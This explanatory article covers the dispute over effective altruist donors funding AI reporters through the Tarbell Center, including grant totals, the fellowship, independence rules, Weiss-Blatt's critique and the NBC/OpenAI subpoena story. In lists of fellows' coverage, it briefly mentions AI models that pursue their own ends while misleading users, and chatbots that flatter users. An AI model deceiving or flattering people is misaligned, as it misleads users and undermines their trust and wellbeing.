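# The dispute over effective altruist funding of AI journalism through the Tarbell Center

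## How Tarbell is funded and how its money reaches reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is an American nonprofit that trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence and pays them while they work at established news organisations. Most of its money comes from donors who think AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say this funding tilts coverage toward the dangers of AI. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell-paid reporter. Tarbell, its funders and the newsrooms say donors have no say in the reporting. Both sides mostly agree on where the money comes from and what it pays for.

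### The donors and their reasons

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members compare causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on the problem and how much an extra dollar would change. Much of the movement's money goes to global health and farm animals, but many of its donors now rank AI at or near the top. They worry that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future, which they call existential risk, for instance because companies build systems that nobody can control. Such a disaster would affect all later generations, so by the movement's criteria even a small chance of it matters a lot.

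Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the most important donor in this dispute. It manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Tani, a series of critical stories in Politico had bothered the foundation, and it hired more political communications staff around the time it changed its name. Its director of communications, Naina Bajekal, told Tani that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "could also pose some unprecedented risks". Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has taken four Tarbell fellows.

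### From a training charity to a journalism centre

Tarbell began as one programme of Training for Good, a charity that Cillian Crosson founded in 2021 to move people into careers with a large social benefit. Crosson had gone through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new nonprofits. In its first year, Training for Good tried about seven programmes and dropped six. It then narrowed its work to fellowships that put people straight into a first job, including one for European technology policy and one for journalism.

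The Tarbell Fellowship was initially open to subjects beyond AI. In September 2022 Crosson and Training for Good posted *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They wanted early-career journalists who would cover neglected topics "such as global poverty and existential risks", and they chose seven people from more than 950 applications. An early fundraiser for the fellowship described four of them. One expected to cover global development at Time, another expected to cover nuclear policy and national security at Semafor, and a third was writing about intimate partner violence for the New Yorker. Only one of the four planned to write about risks from AI.

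In the next call, for the class of 2024, the subject changed to emerging technology and "especially artificial intelligence". The Tarbell Fellowship told forum readers that people who wanted to reduce risks from advanced AI were neglecting journalism as a career, and that reporters could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". The programme has since become its own organisation, with Crosson as executive director and about a dozen staff. Besides the fellowship, it runs residencies for senior writers, publishes Transformer, which covers AI, and makes reporting grants to journalists. In October 2026 it added grants to news organisations, for which it has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

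In a September 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center argued that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism, mass unemployment or systems that escape human control. It said newsrooms would probably not cover these risks urgently enough, partly because they are short of money and partly because many journalists doubt that the risks are real. Tarbell wanted reporters to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and it hoped to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

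### How much money, and from whom

The first grant from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, came in September 2023, when Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 to Training for Good. The money paid for the fellowship, the charity's general running costs and a longer stay for one current fellow. The foundation later raised the sum, which Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists as $999,000. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which has a copy of the grant text, dates the increase to February 2025. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so its stated aim was to build a field of people working on catastrophic risk, with journalism as the means. Open Philanthropy gave a further $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025.

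Those three grants come to $4.7 million, which is far short of the present total. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, runs a database called Trace that gathers grants from public sources. The figures in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* run from 2022 to autumn 2026 and add up to $25,993,457:

| Donor | Total given | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 5 | 89% |
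| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 3 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 1 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | 7 | under 1% |

If the three dated grants are among Coefficient Giving's five, the other two total about $18.4 million. Most of that probably arrived after the summer of 2025. In its September 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center was still seeking $6.4 million to expand. It also planned a $500,000 pilot of institutional grants, and a year later it could promise twenty times that amount.

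Jaan Tallinn, the second-largest donor, is an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and has spent years funding work on existential risk. His most recent gift, $807,000 in September 2026, went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme. The EA Infrastructure Fund pools donations to pay for the effective altruism movement's own projects and institutions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. It provides a tiny share of Tarbell's funding, but it was the donor OpenAI complained about to NBC News, because the institute also appeared in the story.

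The total needs a few corrections. The EA Infrastructure Fund's money, which Longterm Wiki dates to October 2022, covered a year's budget for Training for Good, including salaries and stipends for trainees in AI governance as well as journalism, so only part of it can have reached the fellowship. Trace also still counts six donations made through Manifund, totalling $28,650, that Tarbell returned in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists seven donors who are missing from Trace, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. It gives no sums for them.

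Without the returned donations and the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 91%. Including the missing donors would lower it by an unknown amount, but unless one of them gave millions, roughly nine dollars in every ten still come from that one foundation.

### How a fellow gets into a newsroom

The fellowship is the oldest way this money reaches reporters. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, a guide for applicants, gives the timetable for the class that starts in June 2027. Applications closed on November 22, 2026. Over the winter, candidates take a work test and then interview with Tarbell. They interview with newsrooms in February and March, and Tarbell announces the fellows in late March.

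Tarbell chooses candidates before newsrooms meet them. According to Job Today's *Program Director, Fellowship*, Tarbell's advertisement for someone to run the programme, the director reads applications and writing samples, conducts interviews and makes the final selection decisions. A newsroom can presumably still turn a candidate down.

What Tarbell looks for has changed from one call to the next, and so has the pay:

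| Class | Annual stipend or salary | Whom Tarbell hoped to attract |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to $50,000 | Journalists interested in topics "such as global poverty and existential risks" |
| 2024 | $35,000–$50,000 | People with "a deep understanding of artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | Up to $50,000 | People "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" |
| 2026 | $60,000–$80,000; senior fellows $90,000–$110,000 | People "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" |
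| 2027 | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 | "Journalists and subject-matter experts interested in covering artificial intelligence" |

The Tarbell Fellowship's call for 2025 had the most pointed wording. It described the "ideal applicants" as people who were worried about AI, though others could still apply, and it repeated the line about journalism being a neglected career for those who want to reduce AI risk. A year later the fellowship had dropped both statements, though it was still recruiting on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also reached working journalists through the trade press, where *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) gave the pay figures for that class. The criteria had never been only about AI. For 2024 the fellowship asked for strong writing, persistence and a wish to understand the truth of a story "even when it conflicts with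 prior beliefs".

Those admitted train for three months before they enter a newsroom. The current course is remote and full-time, with guest lectures and graded assignments on AI and journalism, and ends with a week-long in-person meeting. The 2024 class got only eight weeks of training, at about ten hours a week. Tarbell chooses the course content and speakers. According to Job Today's listing, past speakers include Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; and Kevin Roose of the New York Times.

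The placement then runs for nine months, from September to May. Tarbell pays the fellow and the host newsroom gets a full-time AI reporter, which is why some critics call the arrangement free labour. Tarbell may also fund an extension. The guide for 2027 mentions a possible extra year, and by September 2025 Tarbell had funded some former fellows for a further twelve months at the same outlet.

Host newsrooms direct the fellows' day-to-day work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under those organisations' editors, not under Tarbell, though none would discuss it on the record. The Verge treats its fellows much like junior employees. Semafor, where Tani is media editor, had a fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

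The programme grew from seven fellows in its first class to 16 in 2025, and Tarbell planned for 20 in 2026, five of them senior. The 2025 hosts included the Los Angeles Times, Time, the Guardian, Bloomberg and NBC News, as well as specialist outlets such as Lawfare, which covers law and national security, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. CBS News has since joined them, and Tarbell now counts NPR, CNBC and USA Today among its partners. By Tarbell's own count, 42% of former full-time fellows had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets as of September 2025.

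### The rules on independence

Tarbell describes two firewalls, rules that keep those who give money out of decisions about what to report. The first is between Tarbell and its donors. Crosson told the Washington Examiner that Tarbell "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, 2025), and Tarbell's website adds that donors have no editorial control over what fellows produce. Coefficient Giving also says it has no part in coverage decisions. This rule governs what donors may do after the money has arrived, but they still decide whether to give again and how much.

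The second firewall separates Tarbell from the host newsrooms. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". This firewall applies once a fellow starts work at the host, and it covers which stories to pursue, how to frame them and what to publish. Tarbell itself chooses and trains the fellows.

Tarbell also says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The mission statement in Idealist's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* makes a similar commitment for all of Tarbell's programmes, but adds that some "have priority focus areas". This means Tarbell may favour certain subjects while promising not to favour certain opinions about them.

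The remaining rules are about openness. Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, so anyone can check whether an organisation in a story also helped pay for the reporter. It also asks host newsrooms to add a disclosure telling readers that Tarbell supported the work, but editors decide whether to include it. NBC News added one to its story about OpenAI after the company complained.

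## Nirit Weiss-Blatt's argument that the money shapes AI coverage

Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that a few rich donors have paid for so many groups warning of an AI catastrophe that the whole public debate has turned into a panic. Her complaint goes beyond what Tarbell's firewalls cover, which is who assigns, edits and pays for individual stories. Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher and a former research fellow at the University of Southern California's journalism school, according to Freethink's *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*. She wrote a book on the "techlash", the turn in opinion against the big technology companies, and now writes a newsletter called AI Panic.

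### Her writings and the funding totals

Weiss-Blatt dates the change in coverage to early 2023. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, her review of the year for the technology blog Techdirt, she recalled that newspapers had at first worried about copyright and about students cheating with ChatGPT. In February 2023 Kevin Roose of the New York Times published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Headlines then grew more extreme, and in June Time put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Two open letters added to the alarm. One, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The other, organised by the Center for AI Safety, compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt says Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of that centre's funds.

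By Weiss-Blatt's count, effective altruist organisations had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to groups working on existential risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy was the main source. She took the figures from the donors' websites and public lists of donations, and left out grants for work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. She concluded that in 2023 the movement "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation".

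The total has since doubled to "over $1 billion". Weiss-Blatt settled on that figure in a post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks, where she corrected two summaries that put the funding at $500 million and $883 million. Both had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which brings them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 she had also mapped hundreds of organisations and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. The other big donors on her list are Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

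The larger figure is weaker than the smaller one. The institute's $665 million makes up between 43% and 57% of it. That sum is apparently the value of a cryptocurrency gift to the institute in 2021, which may be very different from what the institute has spent on AI. Weiss-Blatt's descriptions of the institute's finances are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 she wrote that Elon Musk had provided nearly 90% of its funds, which can't be right for any period that includes the cryptocurrency gift unless Musk gave billions.

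In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argued that reporters who quote warnings of catastrophe rarely mention the movements and donors behind the people giving them. She asked newsrooms to find out who is warning, which ideas shaped the warning and "Who underwrites their work?" She wanted them to put the warnings in context, not to denounce every effective altruist. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) applied the same test to a documentary that presents the campaigner Tristan Harris as standing between the optimists and the pessimists. She pointed out that his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk.

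Weiss-Blatt's work matters to the dispute because Moskovitz and Tallinn, who are central to her account of the field, are also Tarbell's two main sources of money. The Techdirt review, the Freethink article and the review of the documentary don't mention Tarbell or Transformer. Others, including the Washington Examiner, accused the fellowship directly.

### From donors to coverage

Applied to Tarbell, the argument has four steps:

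1. A few donors pay for most of the organisations that warn about an AI catastrophe.
2. These donors want the public and lawmakers to fear AI.
3. They pay for journalism as well as for research and lobbying.
4. Coverage of AI is therefore more alarmed than it would otherwise be.

Public grant records are good evidence that the money is concentrated, but it is less clear that the organisations act together. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt suggests. Her map includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and groups can use the same language without taking instructions from anyone. Weiss-Blatt replies that the movement is "top down" and not grassroots, but she has described at least one exception. In a December 2025 article, she wrote about Stop AI, a protest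 group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All". Its alarm is among the most extreme, yet she noted that it runs on volunteers and lacks the big donors' support.

The donors' funding of journalism is also documented, but her totals are a poor guide to its size because they also cover research, think tanks, scholarships and even retreats in an English manor house. When she published the half-billion figure, the dated grants that could have reached Tarbell came to about $1.2 million, or roughly a quarter of 1%. Tarbell has received far more since then, though its $26 million is still under 3% of a billion. Some of the journalism money also has a stated purpose other than AI. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left magazine, for reporting on abundance, progress and economic growth, although the Washington Examiner pointed out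 that the magazine had since run several pieces critical of AI companies.

This leaves motive and effect, the two steps on which the sides really disagree.

### What the donors and Tarbell's staff want

Weiss-Blatt's most concrete evidence about motive comes from campaign groups. Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, summarised her findings on the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. Both ran surveys to learn which messages best persuade people that AI will cause human extinction. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. The grant to Harris's centre for "messaging cohesion" looks similar, though neither example concerns Coefficient Giving. Campaigners for most causes also test their slogans, and people who sincerely expected a disaster would do so too.

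The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. A critic could call this a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals and might gain from public worry about safety. But the two men also helped to build one of the leading AI companies, which would be odd if they simply wanted to turn people against the technology.

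The best evidence about Tarbell itself is in two Effective Altruism Forum posts by people who worked there. Both said they were giving personal views that colleagues hadn't reviewed.

*The Case for Journalism on AI*, written in early 2025 by a new employee with the username michel, argues that journalism can "helpfully steer AI development" and lists cases where it may have done so. Vox revealed OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and the company promptly changed them. 404 Media reported that an AI platform was generating images that could count as child pornography, and a cloud provider cut the platform off. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce on advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt cites the same essay in her Freethink article as an example of frightening coverage that drew huge numbers of readers.

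michel also wrote that grantmakers value one more AI journalist above one more AI policy or alignment researcher. Critics can reasonably conclude from this that funders see reporting as a way to change what governments and companies do. Tarbell's defenders can point out that the Vox and 404 Media stories were ordinary accountability reporting, which most editors would have been glad to publish whoever paid. They can also cite michel's statement that "journalism differs from advocacy" and should lead with questions. The claims of impact are modest, too. In a footnote about the coverage of European AI law, michel called the evidence anecdotal and said the effect of a single piece is hard to measure.

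Below the post, a reader responded to michel's complaint that many outlets treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. The reader said it would be "a huge mistake" to make support for journalism depend on such views, because scepticism about rapid progress is legitimate. michel called this "really fair pushback" and agreed that the hype charge had some basis, but still thought too few articles gave the strongest arguments on both sides.

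The second post, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, dates from October 2025. Its author uses the name sawyer and is presumably Sawyer Bernath, whom Manifund lists as Tarbell's operations director. Crosson had asked for the post, which was meant to attract job applicants. "Tarbell is not an advocacy org," sawyer wrote, adding that it often funds reporting its staff disagree with or don't consider the most important. The post gives three reasons for this:

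- Tarbell's staff are probably wrong about some things and wouldn't find out if they supported only people who agreed with them.
- If Tarbell filled newsrooms with reporters convinced of existential risk and made them all write about it, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right!" That would damage Tarbell and "the entire cause of AI x-risk reduction".
- Editors and reporters have much more appetite for ordinary AI stories, and it is hard to tell which stories bear on existential risk, so Tarbell has to fund a lot of work on neighbouring topics.

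The first reason is the one a journalist would want to hear. The other two are about reputation and demand, and a critic can read them as an admission that Tarbell would push existential risk harder if it could get away with it. The post does assume that Tarbell's work should help efforts to reduce this risk, or at least not harm them. Even so, self-interest can restrain an organisation quite effectively. If Tarbell's standing with newsrooms depends on funding a wide range of stories, it has reason to keep funding them whatever its staff believe.

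Together the posts make it hard to claim that Tarbell has no interest in how AI turns out, but they don't support the cruder charge that it pays reporters to frighten people. A funder can hope that more reporting will lead to better policy without caring much what each article says, and it can influence coverage by choosing which people and projects to fund. sawyer comes close to this point in a footnote about trusting the news, writing that a report of an event can be accurate even when the outlet's choice of what to cover isn't good.

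### Whether coverage changed because of the money

Weiss-Blatt's articles don't compare similar outlets with and without the donors' money, or the same outlet before and after receiving it, so they can't show that the donors changed coverage. She cites a rise in alarming headlines alongside a rise in funding. The timing does not fit well with Tarbell as the cause, because Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the fellowship in September 2023, after the Bing story, both open letters and Time's cover.

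The dates fit better if the money influenced coverage through the people reporters quote. Open Philanthropy provided most of the Center for AI Safety's funding, and the centre organised a letter about extinction that made news around the world. This is probably the clearest link Weiss-Blatt draws between a grant and coverage. But the New York Times headline she cites read "Industry Leaders Warn", and a statement by the heads of AI companies that their own product might wipe out humanity would surely have made news without a grant.

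Weiss-Blatt also gives other explanations for the alarm in AI coverage. In her Freethink article, she blames competition for readers, the human tendency to notice threats and a lifetime of films about rebellious machines. A Guardian journalist told his followers that the paper's piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its piece on best cases. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told her that reporters see their job as holding companies to account, which praise doesn't do. All these pressures would exist without Moskovitz's money, and in her articles she doesn't separate their effect from that of the grants.

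Researchers disagree about whether AI coverage is alarmist. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about helpful or positive uses of AI. But Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviewed a decade of research and found that reporting often amplified the industry's promises. Most of those studies predate the chatbot boom, and the review allowed that early work on British headlines, which swung between promise and danger, might be closer to Weiss-Blatt's concerns. Dubèl, Wolfers and Jonkman pointed out in *The next media fueled moral technology panic* that theorists have usually assumed the press causes panics about technology, but there is little evidence on how far it does. Weiss-Blatt reviewed ten studies of AI coverage in spring 2026. According to the summary in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, she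 complained that they had missed organised activity by online creators and influencers, which is a different channel from newsrooms.

Adelstein told Roytburg that AI developers themselves see a few per cent chance of AI causing human extinction, and that rich people's agreement "isn't an argument against it". If the danger is real, money that made coverage more "alarmed" might also have made it more accurate. Weiss-Blatt thinks the extinction scenarios are "riddled with holes", and the strength of her case depends largely on that judgement.

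### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave her research its largest audience. In November 2025 he cited it in a post on X, where he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". He offered a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

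This claim goes well beyond adding up grants. China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect such a poll, including state control of the press, and the result doesn't show what respondents had read. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that concern about AI's risks was "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Its statement didn't address whether the grants had moved public opinion.

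Adelstein answered more directly that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the things the billionaires discuss. If donors had manufactured the distrust, the public would presumably share the donors' particular fears. Weiss-Blatt's later work supports him. According to Reletter, she told her newsletter's readers in spring 2026 that years of "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate" with the public. She can still maintain that the campaign distorted news coverage, but it is hard to see how messages that didn't catch on could explain why Americans distrust AI.

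Sacks repeated the charge after he had left the White House and started his own political fundraising committee to influence AI policy. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the "follow the money" case because they wanted AI left unregulated. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups were also working hard to publicise the risks, and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

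## The fellows in newsrooms: NBC News and the reviews of their coverage

Weiss-Blatt's argument covers the whole public debate about AI, but the best-documented complaint about Tarbell's own money is about one article that a Tarbell fellow wrote for NBC News in October 2025.

### The NBC News story and OpenAI's complaint

The fellow reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Elon Musk and suggested that the nonprofits had links to him. The groups called the subpoenas far too broad and said they looked like intimidation. One of the groups, the San Francisco Foundation, posted an excerpt from the story on October 15 under the headline *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In the excerpt, the foundation's chief impact officer, Judith Bell, argues that OpenAI built up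 its wealth "for the explicit, charitable purpose of benefiting humanity". The story also included the Future of Life Institute among OpenAI's opponents.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. It pointed out that Tarbell paid the author and that the Future of Life Institute helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. It must have done so within about a month, because a November 14 Washington Examiner article mentions it. Readers of that article couldn't have known that NBC had added the disclosure late. Tani reported the complaint on December 7.

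The story's accuracy, its author's conflict of interest, and when NBC told readers about that conflict are best considered separately.

The facts in NBC's story hold up well against other coverage. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, covered the subpoenas separately for the news site Puck. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, had just described in a widely read post how OpenAI served him with two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for him personally. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that the company wanted his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about a state AI law that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an advocacy group, later gave a similar account, which Futurism reported. He said the company had asked about every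 congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding. The two sides disagree about the company's motive, and NBC's headline presented the claim that OpenAI was silencing critics as an accusation.

The author had a small conflict of interest because the story cast the Future of Life Institute, a donor to Tarbell, as a possible victim. Based on the dated grants, the institute's $150,000 was perhaps 2 or 3% of what Tarbell had received by October 2025. Nobody has produced evidence that the institute or Tarbell suggested or influenced the story. But a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it, and readers might reasonably have wanted to know about this one.

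OpenAI could have pointed to a bigger conflict of interest, since Tarbell's two main donors had invested early in Anthropic, a competitor that might gain from bad press about OpenAI. Neither Tani nor the Examiner reports that NBC's note mentioned these investments.

NBC's disclosure came too late. Tarbell publishes the names of its larger donors, so NBC's editors could have checked them against the organisations in the story before it ran. They added the note only after the company at the centre of the story complained, and most of the early readers presumably never saw it. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, sensibly tells newsrooms in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) not to limit disclosure to "an intermediary source through which the money passed". He was writing about newsroom tools that AI companies pay for,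 but the rule fits here too, because a line saying that Tarbell supported the story would mean little to a reader who had never heard of Tarbell's donors.

OpenAI had also been asking its critics in court who funded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary, who said the nonprofits "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". The complaint to NBC, though correct about the donor, therefore looks like part of a wider effort to discredit opponents through their funding.

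### What Tarbell, the donor and the newsrooms replied

Crosson told Tani that OpenAI was trying to "discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings", and that investigating powerful AI companies was exactly what journalists should do. This is a good defence of the story, but it doesn't explain why readers had to wait for the disclosure. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". The host newsrooms would vouch for their editors' control only off the record, although the complaint was about openness.

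Bajekal said Coefficient Giving had "every reason to believe" that Tarbell and the host newsrooms keep to standards that produce fair and balanced journalism. As a former executive editor of Time, she probably has a good idea of how much freedom a host newsroom gives a fellow. But she now speaks for Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, and her assurance about its conduct does not cover the Future of Life Institute.

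Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some favourable to AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But with trust in the media at a record low, he thought editors should hesitate before taking in journalists "paid by an outside organization with an ideological point of view". He did not say why Semafor dropped its own fellow, so the decision is not evidence of bias or poor work. A leading expert on ethics in nonprofit journalism declined his request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

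Tofel is much more relaxed about where money comes from. He has long opposed vetting donors for their politics, and says that at ProPublica he would have accepted a cheque from the Koch family, who are well-known conservative donors. He argues that if a newsroom bans some donors, people will doubt that it can cover them fairly and will suspect it of endorsing the rest. He expects many gifts from individuals who have grown rich from AI, and these worry him less than corporate money because the donors will be numerous and have different motives. That reasoning doesn't apply to Tarbell, because it gets about nine-tenths of its money from one foundation.

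### The Washington Examiner's review of the 2025 fellows

Robert Schmad of the Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 class to see whether fellows' coverage leans in a particular direction, which one story can't show. He found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and that many of the angles were popular with effective altruists who work on AI safety.

His examples cover a lot of ground:

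- chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders
- threats to sensitive data
- deepfakes and misinformation
- cheating with AI
- prejudice in AI models
- damage to the historical record
- the electricity that data centres use
- models that pursue their own ends while misleading users

Only the last of these is close to existential risk. The others would interest almost any technology desk, and several have little to do with the fears that distinguish Tarbell's donors. Weiss-Blatt excluded grants for work on privacy, fairness and disinformation from her tally of existential-risk funding, so by her own criteria much of this coverage would not count as existential-risk work.

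Schmad conceded that "a handful" of stories described useful applications of AI, but added that the same writers often wrote negative ones. For instance, the fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese technology firm's researchers had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later covered a study on how chatbots that flatter users may harm mental health. It's hard to see a slant in that pair of articles, since a reporter who covers AI full time will write both kinds.

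The review can't establish a tilt because it omits the number of articles Schmad read, how many fell under each topic, and the other reporters on the same beat. It probably also covered a short period. NBC took on its fellow in September 2025, and if the others started at about the same time, they had been in their newsrooms for roughly ten weeks.

Schmad also noted that negative headlines attract more readers. Weiss-Blatt described the same commercial pressure, which affects every editor regardless of who pays the reporter.

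### What a fair comparison would need

A small example shows how much depends on the missing comparison. All the figures in it are invented.

| Invented figures | Tarbell fellows | Colleagues on the same beat |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories published | 200 | 400 |
| Stories about harms of any kind | 120 (60%) | 220 (55%) |
| Stories about existential risk | 12 (6%) | 8 (2%) |

Sixty percent of the fellows' stories were about harms, compared with 55% of their colleagues' stories. The fellows' figure alone therefore does not show that Tarbell filled newsrooms with pessimists. The gap of five percentage points amounts to ten of the fellows' 200 stories and could be due to chance. With samples of this size, two groups of reporters with identical habits would differ by at least five points about a quarter of the time.

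In the example, however, fellows write about existential risk three times as often as their colleagues do, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. That gap almost disappears in the total for harms. A study that counted deepfakes and human extinction together could therefore wrongly clear Tarbell, or find against it because its fellows wrote a lot about electricity bills.

A serious test would compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues at the same outlets over the same months, sorted by people who couldn't see the bylines. It would also have to examine how fellows cover particular companies. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a later investigation for the Examiner, tied the groups that warn about AI to Anthropic's backers. If the funding biased fellows towards Anthropic, their coverage of the company should be less critical than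 their colleagues', and a count of stories about harms wouldn't detect this.

Even a clear gap would need an explanation. Editors might give fellows the grimmer assignments, or Tarbell might have picked people who were already worried about AI. The critics could fairly count that selection as influence, even if nobody at Tarbell ever worked on a draft.

Comparing fellows with their colleagues would also miss any effect on the amount of coverage. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC announced major layoffs, reportedly for budget reasons, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. This is probably the Examiner's best argument, because a newsroom that is shrinking everywhere else but gets a free AI reporter will publish more about AI, and if most AI coverage is about harms, readers will see more about harms. Measuring this effect would require tracking an outlet's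 total AI coverage before and after the fellow arrived, and comparing it with coverage at similar outlets that had no fellow.

Evidence about the fellows' accuracy is limited. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, wrote in a review on Manifund that they had read the papers they asked about and often asked critical questions. In his experience, their articles contained far fewer factual errors than the average journalist's. He was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he supports the organization. But his claim is about errors, and he said explicitly that he didn't mean the fellows agreed with him.

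### The New York Post's 80 journalists

On May 14, 2026, the New York Post made a much larger claim in *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists*, saying the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms to spread its philosophy. The Post didn't list the journalists or explain its count in the article, and it doesn't appear to have corrected the figure.

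Tarbell's fellows alone can't account for the Post's figure of 80. The classes of 2023, 2024 and 2025 had about 30 members between them, and the 20 places planned for 2026 would bring the total to about 50. The Post also mentions two other programmes: the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network and a residency for reporters run by the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. A photo caption describes the 80 as coming from "foundations that have ties to EA foundations". The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* lists 35 fellows in its first four classes, which would raise the total to about 85 before counting anyone from Omidyar. The Post may have counted differently, for example by including recipients of Tarbell's reporting grants. On any of these counts, 80 would be a total over several years, not the number of reporters working in newsrooms in May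 2026.

The Pulitzer Center is also a strange ally for people who fear extinction. Its fellows have investigated data centres, gig workers and the use of AI in social welfare. It accused technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives", a criticism similar to Weiss-Blatt's, when it introduced its next class in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*.

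The Post also claimed that the three programmes' reporters frequently endorse Anthropic. It cited no examples, while Tani described scoops by fellows that were critical of Anthropic.

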